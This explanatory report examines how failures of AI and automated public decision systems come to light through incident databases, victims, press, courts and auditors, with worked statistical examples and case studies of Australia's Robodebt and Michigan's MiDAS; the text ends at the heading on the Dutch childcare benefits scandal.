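# How AI deployment failures get detected where independent press, courts and auditors are weak

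## What has to happen before an AI failure becomes known

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI), and simpler automated systems, to help decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a visa, and whom an inspector visits. A *deployment failure* is harm or systematic error that such a system causes in real use. The *operator* is the agency or company that uses the system, and the *developer*, which may be in another country, is the company that built it. Most publicly known failures became known through someone outside the operator, such as a person the system harmed, a journalist, a court, an auditor or a researcher. In many countries these people have little freedom or few means to expose failures. Failures there can continue for years without public notice, which raises the question of how far technical monitoring could replace outside scrutiny.

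In an invented case, a couple with two children applies for a housing allowance. The housing office uses a program to score every applicant household for fraud risk. The program wrongly matches the father with a man of the same name who owns two flats, so the score comes out high and a clerk refuses the claim. The family is entitled to the money, so this is a *wrongful denial*. The refusal letter gives unmet conditions as the reason and doesn't mention a score, and the family has never heard of the program.

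The parents, the clerk and the developer each see only part of what happened. The parents know that the office refused them, but not why. The clerk saw the score and has no reason to doubt it. The developer knows how the program matches names but has never seen the file. An official with access to all the files could notice that the office refuses people with common surnames more often, if anyone asked for that comparison.

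### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that a failure must pass through, in order, between causing harm and appearing in a public database.

The first step is detection, which means that the harm occurs and somebody is able to notice it. The family in the example notices because a letter arrives, but a family that a program silently left off a list of eligible households might not. Operators' own monitoring tools also miss a good deal, even in companies that watch their services closely. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases.

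The next step is *attribution*, which means recognising that the harm came from the system rather than from bad luck or a single official. The parents do not know the program exists, so they will probably blame the clerk, or themselves for filling in a form wrongly.

Then someone has to create a record and keep it. For the housing office, this would include the score, the data behind it and the version of the program that ran that day. If the office overwrites its scores every month, an investigator who arrives a year later has no score to check. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need organisational records, such as those showing who approved the system and what changed after launch.

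*Disclosure* is the step at which knowledge of a failure spreads beyond the people who first had it, such as when a clerk talks to a newspaper, a family sues, or an auditor publishes a report. The law requires little of this. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found mandatory reporting of AI incidents only in the rules of the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. Those rules cover a narrow range of systems and events, and they do not require the authorities to publish the reports.

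The fifth filter is capture, the entry of the report into a database. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on volunteers, had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues described it, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit an incident after coming across an article about it. Some use machine translation to cover other languages, but a story that ran only on local radio is unlikely to reach them.

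Last, the report has to fit the database's scope. An *incident* is a deployment failure or near failure as recorded in a public database, and databases define the term differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events that led to actual harm as incidents and records potential harms separately as "hazards". The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident as a "sudden" event that "becomes public", as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues. Read strictly, this definition excludes a program that has wrongly refused a few families every week for six years.

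### How the filters multiply

Mengesha and colleagues write that biases at the different stages "compound multiplicatively". They give no pass rates (the share of failures reaching each filter that get through it), and nobody has measured them for a whole country, so the figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. In the example, two countries each have 1,000 deployment failures in a year.

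| Filter | Pass rate, strong institutions | Failures left | Pass rate, weak institutions | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Detection | 0.5 | 500 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution | 0.6 | 300 | 0.3 | 90 |
| Record survives | 0.8 | 240 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 120 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The table leaves out the scope filter, on the assumption that one database applies the same definition to both countries. The first country ends up with 60 recorded incidents and the second with about one. That is a 67-fold difference, although the two countries differ by no more than a factor of five at any single filter. A reader of the database would conclude that AI hardly ever fails in the second country.

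By the same arithmetic, perfect detection alone would raise the weak country's count from about one to three, and perfect detection and attribution together would raise it to ten. Most of the loss comes later, at disclosure and capture, where monitoring inside the housing office has no effect. Better detection may still help the families a great deal, since an office that discovers its own error can correct it without telling anyone. Whether it does depends on what its managers stand to gain or lose.

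### Counts and rates

Even with a complete list of failures, one would need to know a system's *exposure*, the number of people or decisions it could have harmed, to judge how dangerous it is. A thousand wrongful denials is a rate of one in a thousand if the system made one million decisions, but one in ten thousand if it made ten million. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three quantities: how readily people report incidents, how widely operators use the system, and how often each use causes harm.

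The paper's worked example estimates the number of conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support. It combines OpenAI's published figures on ChatGPT with estimates of user numbers and market shares. By this estimate, conversations in which users sought support rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and the harmful ones rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew while harm per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimate assumes that people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT, and the paper's simulation gave a probability of only 59 percent to the hopeful reading that use rose while harm per use fell.

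A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents for 2024. That count is not directly comparable to the 2.4 million conversations, because a conversation is not an incident and most of them presumably ended without injury. Still, the two incidents were the record for a rich, English-speaking country with many newspapers and active plaintiffs' lawyers, and the larger figure became available only because a developer chose to publish some of its data.

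When a country has almost no recorded AI failures, the sound conclusion is usually that nobody knows how many have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues set a rule that analysts should decline to give an estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude. They say that one of the main faults of incident counting is treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred.

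### What makes the press, courts and auditors weak

Weakness can come from suppression, from lack of money or from lack of skill, and the remedies differ.

Suppression means blocking reporters, judges or auditors from doing their work, or punishing them for it. A reporter who publishes the housing story may be charged under a security law, or a judge who rules for the family may lose their job. A government can also dismiss the head of the *supreme audit institution*, the country's highest public auditor, or keep the auditor's report secret. In the funnel, suppression mainly affects disclosure, because people who know what is wrong may say nothing.

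An AI failure can stay hidden because newspapers, courts and auditors lack money or skill. A newspaper may be free to report that an office's software wrongly refuses rent assistance, but have no reporter who can spend two months on the story. An underfunded court may take four years to hear a family's appeal over one winter's rent, and by then the family has moved and the office has replaced the software. Lack of skill is harder to see from outside. A judge who treats the software's score as a neutral fact will not ask how it was produced. An auditor who cannot query a database will check that the office paid out the right total but won't learn whom it refused.

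Grants and training can help with the last two problems but do little against suppression. If training doubled the weak country's attribution rate in the table, from 0.3 to 0.6, its recorded incidents would rise from 0.9 to 1.8.

International indices give a rough idea of how common these conditions are. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which defends journalists, scores 180 countries and territories every year. RSF takes press freedom to mean journalists' ability to report and share news in the public interest (Modern Ghana, *Press freedom at lowest level in 25 years, warns Reporters Without Borders*, 2026). In the 2026 index, 52.2 percent of countries fall into the two worst categories, "difficult" and "very serious" (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *Reporters without borders*, 2026), up from 13.7 percent in 2002 (World Media Group, *2026 RSF World Press Freedom Index*, 2026).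 Less than 1 percent of the world's population now lives where RSF rates press freedom as "good".

The legal part of RSF's press freedom index fell the most over the past year. RSF's summary, reproduced in ReliefWeb's *2026 RSF Index* (2026), links the longer decline to restrictive laws, especially on national security, which it says erode the right to information even in democracies. GIJN's *Reporters Without Borders* (2025) noted a separate financial problem, which was that the previous year's index found media in difficult economic conditions. The index is a poor guide to reporters' technical skill, because a country can score well even if none of its reporters know how to test a scoring program.

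The usual source on courts is the Rule of Law Index, published by the non-profit World Justice Project. It scores 143 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 1 on eight factors, including civil justice, open government and constraints on government powers. The scores are based on more than 215,000 household surveys and 3,400 surveys of lawyers and other experts, so they measure what people experience and perceive. Libertad Digital's *El 62 % de países del mundo sufre un deterioro* (2026) reported that 62 percent of countries had a lower overall score in the October 2026 edition than a year before. Civil justice, which a family might turn to after a refused claim, weakened in 64 percent of countries, and judicial limits on government power weakened in 63 percent. Many of the changes were small. China's overall score dropped by less than 1 percent and Mexico's by 2.7 percent.

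There is less data on auditors. The Rule of Law Index has an item on independent auditing and review, which covers both auditors and ombudsmen, the officials who handle complaints against the state, and measures how independent people perceive them to be. It does not score supreme audit institutions separately, or show whether an audit office may inspect a program's code or has anyone able to read it.

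The downward trend also affects how to read incident counts over time. Mengesha and colleagues argue that two years can be soundly compared even when the true level is unknown, because a stable bias cancels out. This holds only if the pass rates stay constant. If the disclosure rate in the table's strong country fell from 0.5 to 0.4, its recorded incidents would drop by a fifth, from 60 to 48, even though the number of failures remained 1,000.

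National scores also hide weak spots inside strong democracies. The United States ranked 27th of 143 in 2025, but its overall score had the sixth largest decline that year. Business Law Today's *Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens, WJP Index Finds* lists among the causes a perception that government officials escape sanctions for misconduct. New Zealand ranks seventh in 2026, but LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) reports that it fell from sixth to ninth on open government in a year, while its civil justice rank improved. The differences can be larger below the national level. A town's last newspaper may have closed, the law may exempt a border agency from document requests, or migrants without papers may not dare to complain. These local conditions matter more than the country's rank to the people a particular office scores.

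### Sudden failures and slow ones

When a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, there is a body and a vehicle at a known time and place. Bystanders can see what happened and which machine did it, so the failure is detected and attributed within minutes. Mengesha and colleagues list such cases among those most likely to enter a database, along with shocking chatbot answers that spread online. A government can still suppress the news, but it has to act against people who already know what happened.

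The housing program harms people one refusal letter at a time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the office wrongly refused 5 percent of entitled applicants before the program and 8 percent after. In a district with 100 entitled applicants, wrongful denials rise from about 5 to about 8. Chance alone moves that number by about 2 in either direction (the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2), so nobody in the district could tell that anything had changed. Among 10,000 entitled applicants, wrongful denials rise from about 500 to about 800, and the standard deviation is only about 22, so the increase is about fourteen standard deviations. That is overwhelming evidence of a change, but only someone who has all 10,000 files and can establish which refusals were wrong would be able to see it.

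Sidhu and colleagues say that operators and developers may be unable to detect failures with diffuse effects, and that detection then relies entirely on reports from the people affected. That claim is too strong for the housing office, which has the files and could re-examine a sample of them. It fits harms that occur outside the operator's data, such as an eviction three months after the refusal. But each family sees only its own refusal, not the rate across all families, so somebody has to gather the cases. This could be an auditor with a legal right to the files, a court that orders the agency to produce them, or a newspaper that receives letters from several hundred families.

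Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country, whose failure is unlikely to be recorded. The model penalises residents of certain postcodes, but no claimant can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist reports it. The lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

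## What incident databases show about who brings failures to light

Three public databases collect AI failures from around the world, and nearly all of their entries come from news reports. Researchers have used these entries to identify who first made each failure public. It was usually someone outside the organisation that built or ran the system. It is much harder to say whether the same holds for failures that never reached the news.

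### How the databases collect entries

Work began in 2018 on the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is modeled on the accident records that helped make flying safer. Volunteers submit news articles, along with some academic papers, legal filings and social media posts, and human editors decide whether each submission describes a distinct incident. In the first half of 2026, AIID held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

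*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) in May 2024. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the most active submitters are current or former AIID editors, and that most other submitters have sent in only one report.

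The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on software instead of volunteers. A news-intelligence platform supplies groups of articles about the same event, and large language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some are duplicates, because the software uses a four-day window and may treat a follow-up article a week later as a new event. Others are general articles about a problem. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for chatbots and self-harm in the United States, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

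AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), like AIID, takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Its scope is wider than AIID's and includes misleading marketing and job losses. It listed 1,009 incidents and 411 broader "issues" in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

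The most recent count that covers AIAAIC is in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which merged all three databases in September 2026. After removing duplicates and events without actual harm, it counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 appeared only in AIM.

The choice of database can therefore determine what a study finds. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from AIID.

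### Who disclosed 202 incidents

When a database entry cites a newspaper article, someone other than a journalist may have discovered the failure. If the article reports a lawsuit, for example, the plaintiff brought the failure to light. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) examined 202 AIAAIC reports on privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and recorded who had first revealed each incident to the public. Two researchers coded every report separately and then settled their disagreements.

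| Who disclosed the incident | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other government bodies | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| Developers, operators and holders of large datasets | 13 | 6% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
| Security researchers who look for flaws ("white-hat hackers") | 2 | 1% |
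| Not specified | 14 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some incidents had several disclosers. The row for developers and operators slightly overstates their share. Three of its 13 incidents were disclosed by organisations, such as social media platforms and online forums, whose content other companies had taken to train their models. Developers and operators disclosed the other ten, about 5 percent.

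Victims come first in the table, but unlike the family in the housing example, many of them could see that AI was involved. This category includes a journalist whom a chatbot falsely accused of serious crimes, a woman whom a shop's face recognition system mistook for a banned shoplifter, customers who objected to a design program's new terms of service, and South Korean parents who opposed AI textbooks before their children had used them.

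The mix of incidents skews the result in the same direction. Fake images, impersonation and other fabricated content make up 78 of the 202 incidents, or 39 percent. People who appear in a fake video, or who see one online, are well placed to report it. False or unexpected behaviour by a system, the type closest to the housing program's error, accounts for only 20 incidents.

Hadan and colleagues found a different pattern when a government body was responsible. Outside investigators (the media, public authorities and researchers together) were then the main source of disclosure, with 13 incidents. That is a small number, but the finding fits failures in which each affected person sees only the one letter they receive.

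The table also gives a rough estimate of how much of this record depends on the press and public authorities. The three groups of outside investigators disclosed 108 different incidents. Researchers and fact-checkers took part in 22 of these, so the media and the authorities must have disclosed at least 86, and at most 95 if they never disclosed the same incident. That is 43 to 47 percent of the sample. Some of these failures would have come out anyway, perhaps a year later through a victim. But the figure leaves out the press's role in publicizing failures that others disclosed. A victim's complaint about face recognition, for example, usually has to appear in print or online before a volunteer can submit it to AIAAIC, so many of the 76 disclosures by victims and the public also needed a reporter.

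The sample also missed relevant cases, as Hadan and colleagues found when they tested it. They started from 622 reports and kept the 210 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. Of 20 unlabelled reports they checked at random, 12 also fitted their definitions. If that proportion held for all 412 unlabelled reports, the study left out roughly 250 relevant cases, more than it analysed. The researchers saw similar patterns in the 12, but these are too few to show whether the shares in the table would stay the same.

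### Why companies and governments rarely report failures

Other measures also show that developers and operators seldom speak up. Since 2023, AIID's editors have marked entries in which a company or agency publicly acknowledged the incident. Richards and colleagues found an acknowledgment for 5.8 percent of new incidents. This test is looser than the one in the table above, because an acknowledgment counts even if it follows weeks of bad publicity.

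Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must by law describe in their filings any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies that had provided or used the systems. The companies had reported 33 of these incidents, or 1.7 percent. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had not mentioned even the general type of risk, either before the incident or in its next filing.

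The filings more often covered harms that a company may have to pay for. They mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as crashes of cars with driver assistance, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. No filing by Google's parent company Alphabet, before or after, named that type of harm. Securities law would not help with the housing office either, since a public agency has no shareholders to inform. Three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the Commission.

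McGregor (2026), the founder of AIID, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the original hope was for companies and governments to build their own collections of incidents and share them. Eight years later this has not happened, which McGregor attributes mainly to legal liability. A victim suing for damages has to establish a harm, so the victim's lawyer would ask a court to make the company hand over any honest internal record of harms and their causes. The legal risk grew in March 2026, when a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies still collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

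Governments have long collected and shared data on software security flaws, and companies generally accept this because it protects them too. Governments that want to collect data on harmful products face a political fight, because the data can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents and broaden the collection later. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incidents and prepare for federal reporting.

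Security reporting may well be the easiest place to start, but it would miss the housing program's failure, which involved no attack. The liability argument also fits less well where courts are weak. Companies have less to fear there from recording their failures, yet there is no sign that they share more incidents from those countries. The simplest explanation is that nothing requires them to. When a government agency operates the system, the officials who would collect the reports answer to the same ministers as the officials who caused the harm.

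### Why governments stopped 61 systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of automated systems that public bodies had paused or dropped, shows operators more favourably. The researchers at the Data Justice Lab asked experts for examples and searched news stories, government documents and websites. They found 61 cases, of which 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe including the United Kingdom, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. All are in rich democracies, the only places the researchers searched. More than half concerned policing and law, many of them involving face recognition, and 12 concerned welfare and detecting benefit fraud. Besides AI, the list includes rule-based programs such as Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan.

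Of the 61 cases, 18 were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, and in another 12 the public body stopped during development or testing. The remaining 31 systems were already in use. Investigative or critical media coverage helped end 17 of these, and a government review or legal challenge helped end 18, so at least four faced both.

Across all 61 cases, the most common factor was doubt inside government about whether the system worked. It contributed to 31 decisions, compared with 26 for criticism or protest by civil society groups, 24 for critical media investigations and 19 for legal action. Most decisions had more than one cause.

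These figures describe why governments stopped the systems but give little information about who first noticed a problem. Suppose a clerk in the housing office spots the false matches and tells a reporter. The article leads the city council to order a review, the review finds that the program catches few fraudsters, and the office drops it. The study's factors would be media coverage, a government review and doubts about effectiveness, with no record of the clerk. Redden and colleagues report that the factors worked together, and that almost every case with a critical government review also had critical media coverage.

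A government can doubt that a system is effective without being concerned about the people it harms. An office may judge a fraud program by whether it saves more money than it costs. Wrongful denials also save money, at least until somebody appeals, so a program that refuses too many entitled families can look effective by that measure. Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination contributed to only 13 of the 61 decisions.

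Still, the study strongly suggests that operators detect more than they disclose. They disclosed almost nothing in the AIAAIC sample, yet internal doubt was the most common factor among the cancelled systems. The two samples differ in many ways, but a plausible reading is that officials often learn that something is wrong and tell the public late or never. The study cannot show how officials behave where no newspaper or court is likely to ask questions. Its cases came from experts and public documents, so even in Canada the study would have missed a ministry that quietly switched off a harmful program.

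### Regions and languages with few entries

Africa has more than 1.5 billion people, about 18 percent of the world's population. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, found that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for about 1.3 percent of the incidents in AIM and 4.2 percent of those in AIID. Relative to its population, Africa is therefore underrepresented by a factor of about 14 in AIM and a little over 4 in AIID.

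Africa's share of worldwide AI use would be a better yardstick than its share of population, but Iradukunda gives no figure for it. If that share were about 4 percent, AIID's count would be in proportion and AIM's would be a third of what it should be. Whatever the share, the two counts cannot both be in proportion. Part of the difference probably comes from AIID's editors scanning African news sources and fact-checking services.

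Most of the African entries concern deepfakes, scams and fraud. Iradukunda suggests that this is because such harms are easy to discover, while failures inside institutions stay hidden where few people monitor AI. Safer systems are unlikely to explain the low number of African entries, because research that Iradukunda cites found that language models tend to behave less safely in languages with little training data, which include many African languages.

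Every report in AIID was in English until August 2022, when McGregor and Varela announced in *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (2022) that the database would accept reports in 133 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Kinyarwanda, with the help of machine translation. Even so, the eight outlets that had supplied the most reports to AIID by May 2024 were all American or British, led by The Guardian, according to Agarwal and Nene. In AIAAIC, the United States had 424 of 905 entries, while India, with about four times as many people, had 21.

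### What known incidents can reveal about unknown ones

The table of 202 incidents includes only failures that became public, so it cannot be used to rank how well each detection channel works. Suppose a country has 1,000 failures that the people affected can easily see, such as fake videos, and 1,000 that show up only in an agency's files. One in ten of the visible failures becomes public through its victims, and one in a hundred of the hidden ones becomes public through an auditor. The databases then receive 100 incidents from victims and 10 from auditors. Victims account for 91 percent of the known incidents, although they could see only half of the failures. A researcher with only these 110 incidents could not tell this country from one where hidden failures were rare.

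Statisticians can use *capture-recapture*, a method ecologists developed to count animals, to estimate what lists have missed. Ecologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many fish.

The same logic works with lists of incidents. Suppose that list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 60 appear on both. List B caught 60 of the 200 incidents on list A, which is 30 percent. If it also caught 30 percent of all incidents, then its 150 entries are 30 percent of the total, and the total is 500. In general, the estimate is

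N = (size of A × size of B) ÷ number in common = (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500.

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so by the Lincoln–Petersen estimator about 210 would be missing from both. The estimator assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more and no less likely to be on the other.

Lists that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. Suppose the true total is 1,000, so that list A has 20 percent of all incidents and list B has 15 percent. If the lists were independent, they would share 3 percent, or 30 incidents, and the formula would correctly give 1,000. But the editors of both lists read the same papers, so they tend to include the same front-page stories and miss the same stories in small local papers. If this raises the overlap from 30 to 60, the estimate falls to 500, half the true total.

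Failures that no list could catch cause a deeper problem. Suppose newspapers reported exactly 500 failures, and the editors of the two lists picked from these independently. List A includes 40 percent of them (200), list B includes 30 percent (150), and 12 percent (60) appear on both. The formula again gives 500, which this time is the correct number of failures that newspapers reported. It would give the same result whether 600 or 50,000 failures had happened, because both lists draw only on the reported ones.

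The estimate can also be too high. If whoever compares the lists misses 20 of the 60 shared incidents because the two entries use different dates or headlines, the overlap drops to 40 and the estimate rises to 750. This is a real risk with AIM, where one event can have several entries. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases, they instructed their language models to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. That rule is sensible for building a collection, but it would raise a capture-recapture estimate.

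Dependent lists are a problem even in aviation, which has far better records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of accident records from many countries, reports abandoning a plan to estimate missing accidents by comparing the collection with two well-known global lists. The collection already contained both lists, so any overlap would only have shown that the software had read the same files twice. More elaborate statistical models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but they cannot make a list independent of a collection that includes it. The paper warns readers not to treat anything in it as an estimate of events that no authority recorded.

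The AI databases similarly depend on one another. In May 2024, AIAAIC was among the most frequent submitters to AIID, with 25 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues think AIID and AIM probably draw on largely the same news sources. An estimate from these lists would at best approach the number of AI failures reported in the news.

A more useful second list would come from a source that does not depend on reporters, such as an ombudsman's complaint files or a set of benefit decisions that independent reviewers had re-examined. The ombudsman's files could show how many complaints never reached the press, but they would leave out families who did not complain, including those who believed the reason given in the refusal letter. Reviewers could include these families because they can choose files without waiting for anyone to object.

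## How errors in three welfare systems were found, and how late

Incident databases rarely show what officials knew before a failure became public. Inquiries, courts and auditors can sometimes find out, because they can demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them. They have produced unusually detailed records of three welfare failures: Robodebt in Australia, the MiDAS unemployment system in Michigan, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

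Robodebt and much of MiDAS were simple automation that followed rules people wrote, with no model learning from data. *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automated government, classifies programs that match data on welfare claims as rule-based. The Dutch tax authority did use a model that learned from past cases, but only to choose whom to check. From the outside, all three failures looked much as an AI system's failure would. People received a letter demanding money, with no explanation of how a computer had helped to produce it.

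### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depends on them, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt compared the two. The Department of Human Services spread a person's annual pay evenly over the 26 fortnights of the tax year and looked for fortnights in which this average was higher than the earnings the person had reported. It then asked the person to prove that their report was right, and demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

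Suppose a shop worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, $26,000 in total, and then loses her job. From January to June, the second half of the Australian tax year, she claims benefits and truthfully reports zero earnings in each of 13 fortnights. The program divides $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and treats her as earning $1,000 in each. She therefore appears to have hidden $13,000 (13 × $1,000) while claiming benefits.

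Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. At the average earnings of $1,000 a fortnight, she would be entitled to 600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = $200. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid by $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing. The average understates her earnings by the same amount in the months when she worked, but she received no benefits then, so nothing offsets the false debt.

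Averaging gives the right answer only when pay is the same in every fortnight. Officials rarely used it before Robodebt, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the earnings were steady.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that the scheme wrongly took more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and that several people took their own lives while the department was pursuing them for false debts. Other counts are higher, probably because they include people who received a false demand but never paid it. *Technology and Public Law* reports that more than 600,000 people had incorrect or inflated debts. About 450,000 joined the class action, according to The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal*, and the government forgave A$1.76 billion in debts.

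The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, asked for legal advice when it heard of the Robodebt plan. In November 2014, before the first letter went out, government lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts. But Human Services, which had designed the scheme, was under pressure to find savings. The paper that went to Cabinet in March 2015 left out averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. These details come from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, and from a government summary of its findings that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

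Human Services ran a pilot in May and June 2015, started a version with manual processing on 1 July, and put the system online in July 2016. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She later raised the matter with her directors and, in January 2017, with the head of the department. The inquiry found that the head of the department did not engage with her concerns.

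In 2016, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decisions on benefits with its own, began rejecting debts calculated by averaging income. Their hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. The public learned of the problem in December 2016, when many recipients complained and the media reported their stories.

The scheme continued despite the publicity. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the federal government, began an inquiry. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it, falsely claiming that Human Services had since changed the process. The Ombudsman's report in April concluded that the system complied with the law, and both departments kept citing it in the scheme's defence. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one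 senior official had corruptly misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled Social Services during the drafting of the Cabinet paper. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

Two lawsuits forced the government to decide whether averaging was legal. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and Human Services recalculated it within days. The inquiry concluded that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. But government lawyers preparing for the case had advised that Masterton was likely to win and the department should get a senior opinion on the whole scheme. Deanna Amato filed a similar suit in June. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the following month the government's counsel found no arguable defence against Amato's claim. The government announced on 19 November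 2019 that it would no longer raise debts from averages alone. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. It collected employers' taxes, paid benefits and looked for fraud.

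According to *Technology and Public Law*, the fraud rules treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of illegal conduct and led to a finding of fraud by default. If an employer typed the wrong final day of work, for example, an honest claimant could appear to have committed fraud. A mismatch cannot show whether anyone lied, yet claimants were penalized as if they had. The penalty was 400 percent of the sum in question, plus interest. A person accused over $2,000 would owe that sum plus an $8,000 penalty, or $10,000 before interest.

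According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the Detroit Free Press obtained agency records that pointed to a major fault in how MiDAS imported data. The system often accused people of fraud without all the information it needed to decide whether they had committed it.

The same article puts the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more, and *Technology and Public Law* puts it above 40,000. The two figures may cover different sets of cases. A review that became public in December 2016 found a 93 percent error rate among cases the computer had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017). In May 2017 the agency was also reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and had reversed 47.5 percent of those it had looked at that year (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency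 making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). If that rate held for all 28,000 and none of these cases overlapped with the earlier ones, they would add about 13,300 wrongful findings, for a total of at least 33,000.

If anyone inside the agency gave an early warning, it is less well known than Taylor's. Lawyers who represented claimants at appeal hearings noticed that something was wrong. In *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), by the local television station FOX 17, one complained that claimants took time off work and lawyers travelled to hearings, only to see the case dismissed. FOX 17 had been reporting on the system's flaws since about spring 2015, according to its *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Claimants sued in federal court at about the time that reporting began.

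According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. The next month, Grant Bauserman, whom the system had accused of fraud, filed a class action in state court. The state's Auditor General published a critical audit of MiDAS in February 2016, six months after the automatic decisions ended. *Technology and Public Law* attributes the 93 percent figure to the auditors, but the Associated Press traces it to the review that became public ten months after the audit.

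A February 2017 settlement in the federal suit barred automatic fraud findings without human review and required the agency to refund some of the money. In the state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the plaintiffs alleged that the agency had violated their right to due process. The Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages in 2022, and the state settled for $20 million in January 2023, more than nine years after MiDAS went live.

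### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

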